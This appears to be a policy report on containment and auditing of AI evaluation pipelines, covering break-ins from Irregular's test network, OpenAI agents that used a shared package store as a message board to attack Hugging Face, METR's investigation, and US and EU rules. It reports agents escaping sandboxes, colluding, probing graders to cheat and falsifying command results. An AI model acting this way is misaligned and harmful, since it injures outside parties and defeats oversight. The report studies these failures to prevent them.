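| D | 5,000 in May, on machines reserved for D | 5,000 | Notice covering all 5,000 |

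Developer D had its own gateway, but the evaluator had installed the same faulty settings on it, so a rule that covered only shared machines would have left D out. The records also reduce the search from 14,000 runs to 8,200 and rule out developer A.

Under an ordinary clause, C and D might hear nothing until somebody found a break-in by one of their own models. If each run with an open connection has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in a break-in, the chance that their 6,200 runs include at least one is

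1 − 0.9999^6,200 ≈ 46%.

Once notified, C and D can immediately search their transcripts and ask for the matching network logs. Irregular wants evaluators and developers to agree in advance on a framework for sharing such evidence, which would avoid negotiating during an emergency. The evaluator only has to identify the faulty settings, the dates and the recipient's own runs. It doesn't have to tell C or D that the fault was found in B's test, or reveal anything about B's model.

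SC Media's table of evidence and contract triggers lists a fault found in another customer's test under the right to have past runs checked, so the customer has to ask for the check. C and D cannot ask about a fault they have never heard of, so the duty to notify has to come first, as the commentary's text implies. The right to a check is then useful to a developer like A, which may read about the fault in the news and want confirmation that its runs were unaffected.

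The three terms do not require the evaluator to stop using a faulty version. On 10 June the evaluator should withdraw version 14 for every customer, before working out whose runs passed through it. SC Media also sets no deadline for notice, and at Irregular six days passed between Anthropic's discovery and the warning to OpenAI. The word "material" could cause further delay, because an evaluator has reason to regard its own faults as minor. The contract could define any unplanned route out of a test network as material.

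### Different conditions from different customers

Four developers could easily send one evaluator four different lists of conditions. Irregular has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, and often has only two or three days to finish its tests. The evaluator must build and check another configuration for each additional list, and an engineer who forgets to switch settings between customers could open a connection that should be closed.

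Some developers' conditions may also conflict. The Indian Express reports that Irregular sometimes gives a model an impossible task and scores the techniques it tries. Anthropic now wants evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable, but another customer might want to know how its model behaves when a task has no legitimate solution. Developers may also disagree about internet access, since Irregular considers it critical to some realistic tests.

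The evaluator can give every developer the sandbox isolation that the strictest one requires, and a developer that would have accepted less loses little. This approach does not work for the prompt, the tasks, internet access or a monitor that stops runs, because they affect what the test measures. If one developer's prompt forbids an action that another's allows, the evaluator cannot fairly compare their scores. Either the developers must agree on one version, or the evaluator must report the results as coming from different tests.

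A common set of minimum conditions would reduce the work. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out a plan to develop practices with the industry. These could later inform formal standards, though AISI does not intend to mandate them. Four days later, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* mentions independent external auditors among the measures. Irregular's promised white paper may add another list.

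If everyone used the same list, they would also share its omissions. Anthropic's practices, for example, do not include cleaning up the accounts and messages that models leave on outside services. In AISI's test, later agents reused these. Keeping models offline mostly prevents the problem, but Anthropic exempts some tests from this. Customers should therefore be free to add conditions to a common minimum.

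### Commitments without inspection

An evaluator's promise to follow a list of practices is not an audit. For example, Irregular could truthfully have told customers that it checked invented company names against real ones, but its check missed the matching domain.

A commitment has some value because it specifies what the evaluator must do and gives the developer grounds to withdraw its model if the evaluator fails. Irregular also has every reason to avoid repeating the fault, but it had strong commercial reasons to avoid it the first time. It has since set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security and containment, which is sensible, although the team answers to the same management as the engineers whose work it questions.

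Developers could ask for evidence of each practice before they supply a model. The evaluator could hand over the results of connection tests from every machine, the transcripts of the supervised probe and a working solution to each task. To test the monitor, somebody could make a harmless out-of-scope request during a trial run and see whether the run ends. An evaluator that has done what it promised will already have most of this material, so providing it should take little extra work.

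Somebody other than the people who built the environment then has to examine the evidence. A developer's security staff could do this for the evaluator's network, but they could not independently audit a prompt their own colleagues wrote. Whoever does this would also need access, and SC Media's terms entitle customers to information the evaluator has prepared, but not to inspect its systems. Banks often reserve a right to audit important suppliers, and developers could ask for the same.

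### The customer's control over its evaluator

Conditions also give a developer influence over the organisation judging its model. If Anthropic refuses to allow internet access, the evaluator cannot measure what the model would do with it. Confirming that every task is solvable removes one cause of dangerous behaviour, but then nobody observes how the model responds to an impossible task. A developer could use such conditions to avoid unwelcome findings and present its objections as concern for safety, though nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this.

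OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors show how much a customer can control. On 16 November it signed up four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI is again both the subject of the assessment and a party to the terms, although the assessors are not running a shared test environment. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which of its staff they speak to. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property.

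The parent company of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI, but other reporting supports the point about access to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* lists protection "against blind spots" among the reasons for outside testing, but that protection is weaker if the developer chooses which employees evaluators can speak to freely.

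OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Developers also have a legitimate reason to want some control, since they fear that evaluators' staff could carry secrets to rivals. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes one safeguard from an earlier exercise in July and August. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked on devices that OpenAI issued and that never left its premises, a rule that protects secrets without giving the developer a say in the conclusions.

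Control over publication is a greater threat to independence. In the same pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. The evaluators had no right to disclose on their own that anything had been redacted, so readers could not tell whether something important was missing.

Apollo's terms are better in this respect, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

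A contract for a shared pipeline could apply the same principle to containment. The developer could refuse internet access or stop a run that endangered outsiders, and the evaluator could publish that the developer had done so, how many runs were affected, and why. The developer could demand proof that the network was isolated, but it would have no power to approve the score. The contract could also give the developer time to repair a fault before publication, as OpenAI's September principles provide, but it should set a date after which the evaluator may publish even if the repair is unfinished.

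## Independent investigators and standards for evaluators

A contract can entitle a developer to evidence about an evaluator's machines, but someone independent still has to examine that evidence. After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all turned to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviews developers' safety reports and has begun to investigate accidents. Its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face shows that an outsider can learn a lot in a few days, though much depends on the terms it works under.

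### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran this test itself, on its own machines, using ExploitGym, a published benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent (a model working with tools) received a target program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to capture a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task.

The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's research network. They all used the same store and discovered they could leave messages there for one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Agents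 exploited flaws in Artifactory to get onto the internet, found login details that Hugging Face's users had exposed publicly, and broke into the company's production systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's grader worked. They had already worked out the flags from published information, but they expected a second grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI had not set up that check, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it had worked out. The pipeline therefore had both kinds of fault, since it failed to contain the agents and its grader would have accepted a cheat.

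### The missed warnings

The best account of the warnings comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigators.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave notes in Artifactory, and some reach the internet | An internal team observes both |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run that is using Artifactory as a message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
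| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' traffic, and responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI takes it offline and blocks the known routes |
| 7 July | None | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity linked to Artifactory | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in on 20 July |

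Staff responded to every alert, but nobody recognised what the alerts had in common for 22 days after the 27 June alert. The responders had seen the message board in June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it, or did not understand its significance, in early July. The agents built a new board one day after the tests resumed and breached Hugging Face within another three days. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios put these signals in the headline of its report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

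Thompson's advice to describe a failure narrowly is useful here. Many people contributed to the attack, including the people who wrote impossible tasks and the developers of Artifactory. Far fewer decided that the June run could continue or that testing could resume on 7 July. An outside investigator could have asked these decision-makers what they knew at the time, but OpenAI's agreement with the investigators did not cover that question.

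### What the investigators could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and they spoke with nine of its researchers. They could not question the internal research model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had locked it away. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data.

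The investigators had too little material at first, but by the second visit they were working with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter. It then invited the investigators back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. With the enlarged set, the investigators matched 99 out of 100 random messages to an agent.

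If the matches are correct, one failure in 100 gives 95% confidence that the missing share is below p, where

(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 = 0.05,

which makes p about 4.7%. Some transcripts were themselves incomplete, so the investigators put their coverage of the agents' activity on the board at a little over 90%.

Auditors of other pipelines could use this method of comparing two records of the same events. A customer of Irregular could pick random outside connections from the evaluator's network log and look for the transcript that explains each one. This check might have exposed the runs that Anthropic's first search left out.

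On the third visit, the investigators also found that agents had falsified the recorded result of a command in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. An earlier search for deception had missed this. All the examples they found were small experiments, though they could not rule out something subtler. An auditor who has only transcripts from a test of this kind is relying on records that the model may have been able to alter. Network logs stored on separate machines are harder to tamper with.

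Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so three people could not read them all. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked its work but say they might not have noticed if it had lied. Another developer's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's product process its transcripts.

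### What OpenAI's terms left out

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models: which ones took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether they collaborated. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. It was the only question about the evaluation pipeline. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

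According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the analysis to 7–13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. So they could not have judged the response to the June alert, which was also outside the scope of their questions.

OpenAI also named the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser on security and put its own Safety and Security Committee in charge of overseeing the review (OpenAI, 2026). CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. An adviser in that position has a first duty to its client, though it may still do careful work.

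On 28 July, a day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR proposed a more ambitious kind of investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said investigators should also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which it thought could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was closer to the narrower first inquiry that METR suggested for establishing basic facts quickly.

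OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms. They could also state at the top of their report whether important redactions remained unexplained, and they wrote that none did. These terms were better than those of the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, which gave the evaluators no such right.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with developers. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their decisions when drafting the report and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted the investigators to have editorial independence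 and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates aviation accidents in the United States. METR could not demand either, because OpenAI could have refused to admit it.

### METR and Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic did its first review of the break-ins from Irregular's test environment jointly with Irregular, which also investigated on its own. Both companies had a stake in the findings, which is a good reason to bring in METR. Preparing transcripts for METR has already led Anthropic to find the January incident.

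METR does not seem to have published its findings. Its list of publications in late November includes no report on the incidents, but this is only weak evidence, because the list also omits the Hugging Face report.

METR can learn from the transcripts what Claude did and how it reasoned, but not who opened the connection, whether other customers' exercises used the same settings, or whether Irregular's repairs work. For that, METR would need Irregular's configuration records and network logs, and Anthropic cannot grant access to another company's machines. Irregular would have to agree, and its other customers might object if their data was on the same machines. An investigation limited to Anthropic's own records would cover the developer's model and conduct, as the one at OpenAI mostly did, but not the shared part of the pipeline.

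### Why an investigation cannot replace a scheduled audit

An investigation starts only after somebody notices a problem. The January break-in at Irregular went unnoticed for months, and Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was the first to announce it. An investigator who arrives afterwards can't protect the first victim. The organization under investigation also negotiates the scope when it already has some idea of what the investigator might find. With a scheduled audit, the parties can agree on access and publication before anyone knows whose mistakes the auditor will find.

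A scheduled audit at OpenAI in May or June would have had a fair chance of finding the message board. Agents did not need a software flaw to leave the early notes, because OpenAI had given many of them the same credentials for Artifactory. An auditor could have written a harmless file from one test machine and looked for it from another. Finding the route to the internet would have been harder, because agents used flaws that were not publicly known. But an auditor who asked for recent security alerts would have seen the one from 27 June and the advice to let the run continue.

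Audits need to take place after major changes and serious alerts, as well as on a regular schedule. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that evaluation must be continuous because an AI system that passed last month may behave differently today. Test environments also change. OpenAI replaced its Artifactory installation on 6 July and changed the rules around it, and two days later agents had found new ways to use it. An auditor who signed off the network on 1 July would have approved a configuration that was replaced five days later.

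### Two proposals for better audits

The AI Evaluator Forum announced that it would release AEF-1, a new standard for independent evaluations, at its launch event. The standard covers an evaluator's independence, its access to the model and the transparency of its work. Confirmed speakers for the event included people from METR, RAND, SecureBio, Transluce and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

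Developers often control all three, as OpenAI's terms illustrate, so a common standard could give evaluators more bargaining power. If every reputable evaluator insisted on the right to disclose redactions, a developer could not avoid the demand by hiring a less demanding one. But an evaluator that is independent, well informed and open about its methods could still leave a test network connected to the internet, so conditions on containment would have to cover the evaluator's own machines. Evaluators have less incentive to write strict rules for themselves than for their customers.

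AVERI, founded by former OpenAI employees, has proposed something closer to a full audit. Miles Brundage and colleagues at 27 other institutions published the plan, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Auditors would have deep access to confidential information, which they would use to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to judge developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors now typically see only what a paying customer would see. They can rarely examine training data or internal documents, and they tend to study a model separately from the product it is part of. The plan's eight principles include independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring.

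It also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception. METR's work at OpenAI would probably rank near the bottom because it lasted six days, left out the safeguards, and relied on an AI reader that could have misled the investigators. Such a label would help people who might otherwise take any outside review as proof that nothing is wrong.

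Brundage and his colleagues describe audits of developers, which would cover an evaluator's tools only indirectly. If a developer claimed that an outside firm had tested its model safely and found no dangerous hacking ability, an auditor would have to examine the firm's network, tasks and grader to verify the claim. The auditor could do so only if the developer's contract with the firm allowed it. Four developers that all used Irregular might also each send an auditor to inspect the same machines.

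### Evaluators inside the developers

A more continuous arrangement is to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

OpenAI has since gone further in public, signing agreements with METR and three other assessors in November. The pilot review of its monitoring took place in July and August, so it does not count towards the pledge. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but describes neither as embedded work. Anthropic does have some experience of such work. In an exercise published in March, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and found several.

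If OpenAI had had an embedded evaluator in June with access to security alerts and the right to take a concern to senior management, that person might have questioned the advice to let the run continue. The evaluator's mandate would have needed to cover containment as well as the models' behaviour.

In the Irregular case, an evaluator embedded in Anthropic would have seen the prompt and perhaps some transcripts of Claude using the internet, but not the firewall. To monitor a shared test environment continuously, someone would have to be embedded at the evaluator on behalf of all its customers, and neither pledge provides for that.

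### One organisation in several roles

METR's list of publications includes most of the work below, and shows how often it returned to the same two developers in 2026:

| Published | Developer | METR's work |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Anthropic | Review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March | Anthropic | Test of internal monitoring |
| 8 May | Anthropic | Review of part of the February risk report |
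| 26 June | OpenAI | Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before release |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Hugging Face investigation |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before release |
| 20 October and 5 November | Anthropic | Reviews of parts of the August risk report |
| 22 October | OpenAI | Test of internal monitoring |

This experience makes METR a capable investigator, but it can also mean that METR has to judge its own work. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks before the model joined the attack on Hugging Face, so it was the wrong organisation to judge whether its tests should have revealed a tendency to join in. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 in March, when neither party knew that an early version of the model had broken out of a test in January. Nothing suggests that METR held back in either case, but a different investigator would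 not have had this conflict of interest.

When METR (2026) revised its review of Anthropic's February risk report to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, it published both versions and an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic responded. The public cannot make the same comparison for the Hugging Face investigation, because only OpenAI received the earlier drafts.

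METR depends less on developers' money than a commercial auditor would. It took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. But a developer can withhold access as easily as a fee, and METR cannot replace access to OpenAI with a grant. A commercial firm could lose both access and fees, since a company that dislikes an audit it paid for can hire someone else next time.

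One remedy is to have developers pay for audits without choosing the auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. This would suit a shared pipeline well. If an audit costs a fifth of what it is worth to each of four developers, as in the earlier example, splitting the bill reduces each one's cost to a twentieth of that value, and no developer has to volunteer. But the developers should not also choose the auditor through their industry body, because the auditor would then still depend on them for its next job.

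There may be too few independent investigators. METR is among OpenAI's embedded assessors and the speakers at the AI Evaluator Forum, and AISI turned to it too. Dividing the work would help, because studying why a model attacked a stranger requires people who understand AI models, but many ordinary security firms can check whether a network is closed. A firm that sells no model evaluations would have no rival to protect and no earlier test results to defend. If such a firm checked the network, METR could concentrate on the models' behaviour, where it is harder to replace.

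METR also runs evaluations, so it needs an auditor too. On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and that others had later probed its systems. It investigated with its security consultants and believes that no sensitive information was exposed. METR itself also did an initial scan of its evaluations for signs that an agent had hacked outsiders. It said that it had no evidence of such hacking and promised a more detailed account.

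## Laws and official guidance on who must audit

No law seems to have required anyone to inspect Irregular's test environment before models broke out of it. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, California has passed two laws about AI auditors, and three US agencies have issued guidance on containing models during tests. The European Union already has rules on outside evaluation. Whether any of these measures would help with a shared pipeline depends on who has to arrange the audit, who may carry it out, whether the auditor can examine an outside evaluator's machines, and who receives the result.

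### Illinois: an annual audit of the developer

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law borrows much from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act but adds independent audits, which neither of those laws requires. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to verification, since the earlier laws rely mostly on developers' own reports.

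Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places the audit duty on "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI almost certainly qualify. Irregular has no duties under the Act because it does not train such models. AISI has none either, because the Act applies only to nongovernmental bodies.

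Each year the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it manages catastrophic risks, which are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The ten topics it must cover include the use of third parties to assess risks, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the response to incidents, but they do not include the security of an evaluator's test environment.

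What the audit covers therefore depends largely on what the developer writes in its framework. The Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so if a developer promises to obtain proof of isolation before every outside test, the auditor has to check whether it did. If the developer writes only that outside experts test its models, the auditor can confirm this by reading a contract. Illinois can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious legal department may prefer to promise little.

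The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including how it empowers the senior staff responsible for implementation by "its employees, and its contractors". An evaluator that a developer pays is arguably a contractor, and this is the closest the Act comes to covering the evaluator's work. But an auditor can confirm that a senior manager oversees contractors without testing a contractor's firewall. The developer must hand over all materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can't grant access to the evaluator's machines unless its contract with the evaluator gives it that right.

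The Act sets sensible conditions on who may audit. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether free access to a developer's models, like the access METR received from OpenAI, would count. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which people in the field are still writing. AEF-1 and AVERI's assurance levels could become those standards.

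The full report goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials who ask to see the report are also entitled only to a redacted version. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. The evaluator's other customers see only the published versions. A developer could plausibly redact an unrepaired flaw in the evaluator's network on grounds of public safety, and the companies that most need to know about the flaw would then not learn of it from the report.

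### Incidents that Illinois would not hear about

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers only theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer.

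The known break-ins from Irregular's environment would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the reported damage was far below $1 billion. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer, because agents falsified the recorded results of some commands. But OpenAI would have had to report it under the deception category only if the agents had used deception to defeat its controls in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

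The Illinois General Assembly also excluded evaluation from its definition of deploying a model, so a developer that gives an unreleased model to Irregular for testing does not have to publish a transparency report at that point. When the developer later releases the model, it must summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement in its report, but it does not have to describe how they contained the model.

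Members of the public, including an evaluator's engineers or a victim, can also report critical safety incidents. But the Act's whistleblower protections cover only certain employees of developers, so an Irregular engineer who reported a fault would have to rely on other laws for protection.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer might care more about the embarrassment of a missing or critical report. The state can also accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, if the federal document is at least roughly equivalent and includes independent audits.

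### California: rules for auditors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. On 9 September 2026 the state added two laws about the people who might check the claims in these frameworks, but did not require developers to hire them.

SB 813 creates the designation "independent verification organization" for expert AI auditors. A state agency must set the criteria by 1 January 2028, including technical expertise, freedom from the assessed company's control, and fees that don't depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework the first of its kind in the nation. But nobody has to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit to develop or operate a model, according to the text in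 GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

The law could still influence evaluators that want the state's designation. The agency must consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when it writes the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An evaluator that left a test network open might therefore lose its designation, though it could still test models. Designated organisations must send the state an annual report on their methods, governance and funding, but they do not have to include what they found at any developer.

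SB 813 may also help competitors agree on what to check, because the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Where practicable, the agency must accept an audit prepared under other rules for similar requirements under SB 813. That could reduce duplication, but it does not entitle one developer to see an audit another developer paid for.

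AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with California law. Irregular's hacking tests measure what a model can do, so they would not normally count. If Irregular also sold compliance audits, it would have to register for that work.

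The independence rules would bar a registered auditor from evaluating its own work, including any system it materially designed or operated for the company under audit. So Irregular could not perform a covered audit of the environment it had built and run for Anthropic. The rules would also bar an auditor from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held an important role at the audited company in the matter under audit.

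The auditor's report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The report must describe any deficiencies, remedies where appropriate, and any material gaps in the auditor's access. For example, an auditor who could not see an evaluator's network settings would have to say so if those settings were within the audit's scope. The developer could then ask the evaluator for access. Without that disclosure, the developer's managers might assume that the auditor had checked the network.

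### The European Union: evaluators inside the rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 does not require an independent audit, but Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

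A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories include the evaluators' available reports in the model report they send to the AI Office.

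An external evaluation under the code tests the model, so it too can depend on a faulty environment. The code requires evaluators to have appropriate information-security protocols. A developer could interpret that as requiring a properly isolated network, but the more natural reading is that the protocols protect the developer's secrets. The code doesn't require any particular party to verify the protocols by inspecting the machines.

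Another provision could make containment harder to check. Signatories promise not to undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluator's express permission. This stops a developer from learning the test and training its next model to pass it. But Anthropic found the break-ins at Irregular by searching its own transcripts, which it could not have done if it had kept none. The contract should give the developer permission to monitor runs for outside access, and perhaps to keep sealed records that it can open if a fault emerges.

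It is also unclear whether the Act covers accidents before release. Article 2 excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this exclusion covers a model that was supposed to attack a simulation but reached the internet by mistake. If the Act does apply, the duty to report again belongs to the developer, and the code gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

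### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump promised to name someone to oversee it. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

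All four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's environment signed the accord, but Irregular did not. It is unclear whether the external auditors would examine outside evaluators or who would receive their findings. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor to review its own controls, even if no one examined the shared test environment. Still, a developer's customers and board can hold it to this public commitment well before the Illinois duty begins.

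### Ten practices for training and evaluation

The guidance issued on 16 October deals much more directly with test environments. It comes from three US agencies: NIST, which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. According to the National Law Review, it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. That description fits evaluators such as Irregular as well as it fits developers.

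The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit, so AISI's July test would count even though AISI had left its rule about internet use out of the prompt. An action does not count as uninstructed if the operator ordered it or an attacker planted the instruction.

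The break-ins at the company with the matching name are a harder case. The models had instructions to attack a company of that name, so a developer might argue that they were following instructions. The operator probably meant the simulated company, which would mean the models left the implied scope. A contract could prevent this dispute by defining any action on an outside system as an incident.

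A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. This category is particularly useful for a shared pipeline because it can include an open connection that no model has yet misused, which triggers no action under the Illinois law.

The agencies advise organisations to use independent external auditors as part of their preparation. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that these auditors would assess the controls and the monitoring of agent tests. He adds that critics want OpenAI and Anthropic to rely less on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood, and more on established security firms. The critics have a good point when the task is checking a network rather than studying a model's behaviour.

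Under the guidance, an organisation should also assess the risks before it begins training runs or evaluations, and start or resume them only when its senior managers are satisfied. One assessment can cover many runs, which makes the rule practical for an evaluator that performs thousands in three days. But someone must decide when a change of settings requires a new assessment, or the approval will remain in force after the settings it was based on have changed.

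When a developer sends its model to an evaluator, both organisations have leaders who could give this approval. Each could sign on the assumption that the other had looked at the network. Approval is also only as good as the information behind it, as OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July showed. The agencies recommend several checks that would give leaders better evidence before a restart:

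- Rebuild the environment from verified copies of the software.
- Confirm that the monitors, logs, shutdown controls and limits on outgoing connections all work.
- Replay the incident, for example, to see whether the new controls would have caught it.
- Record the decision to resume and the risk that remains.

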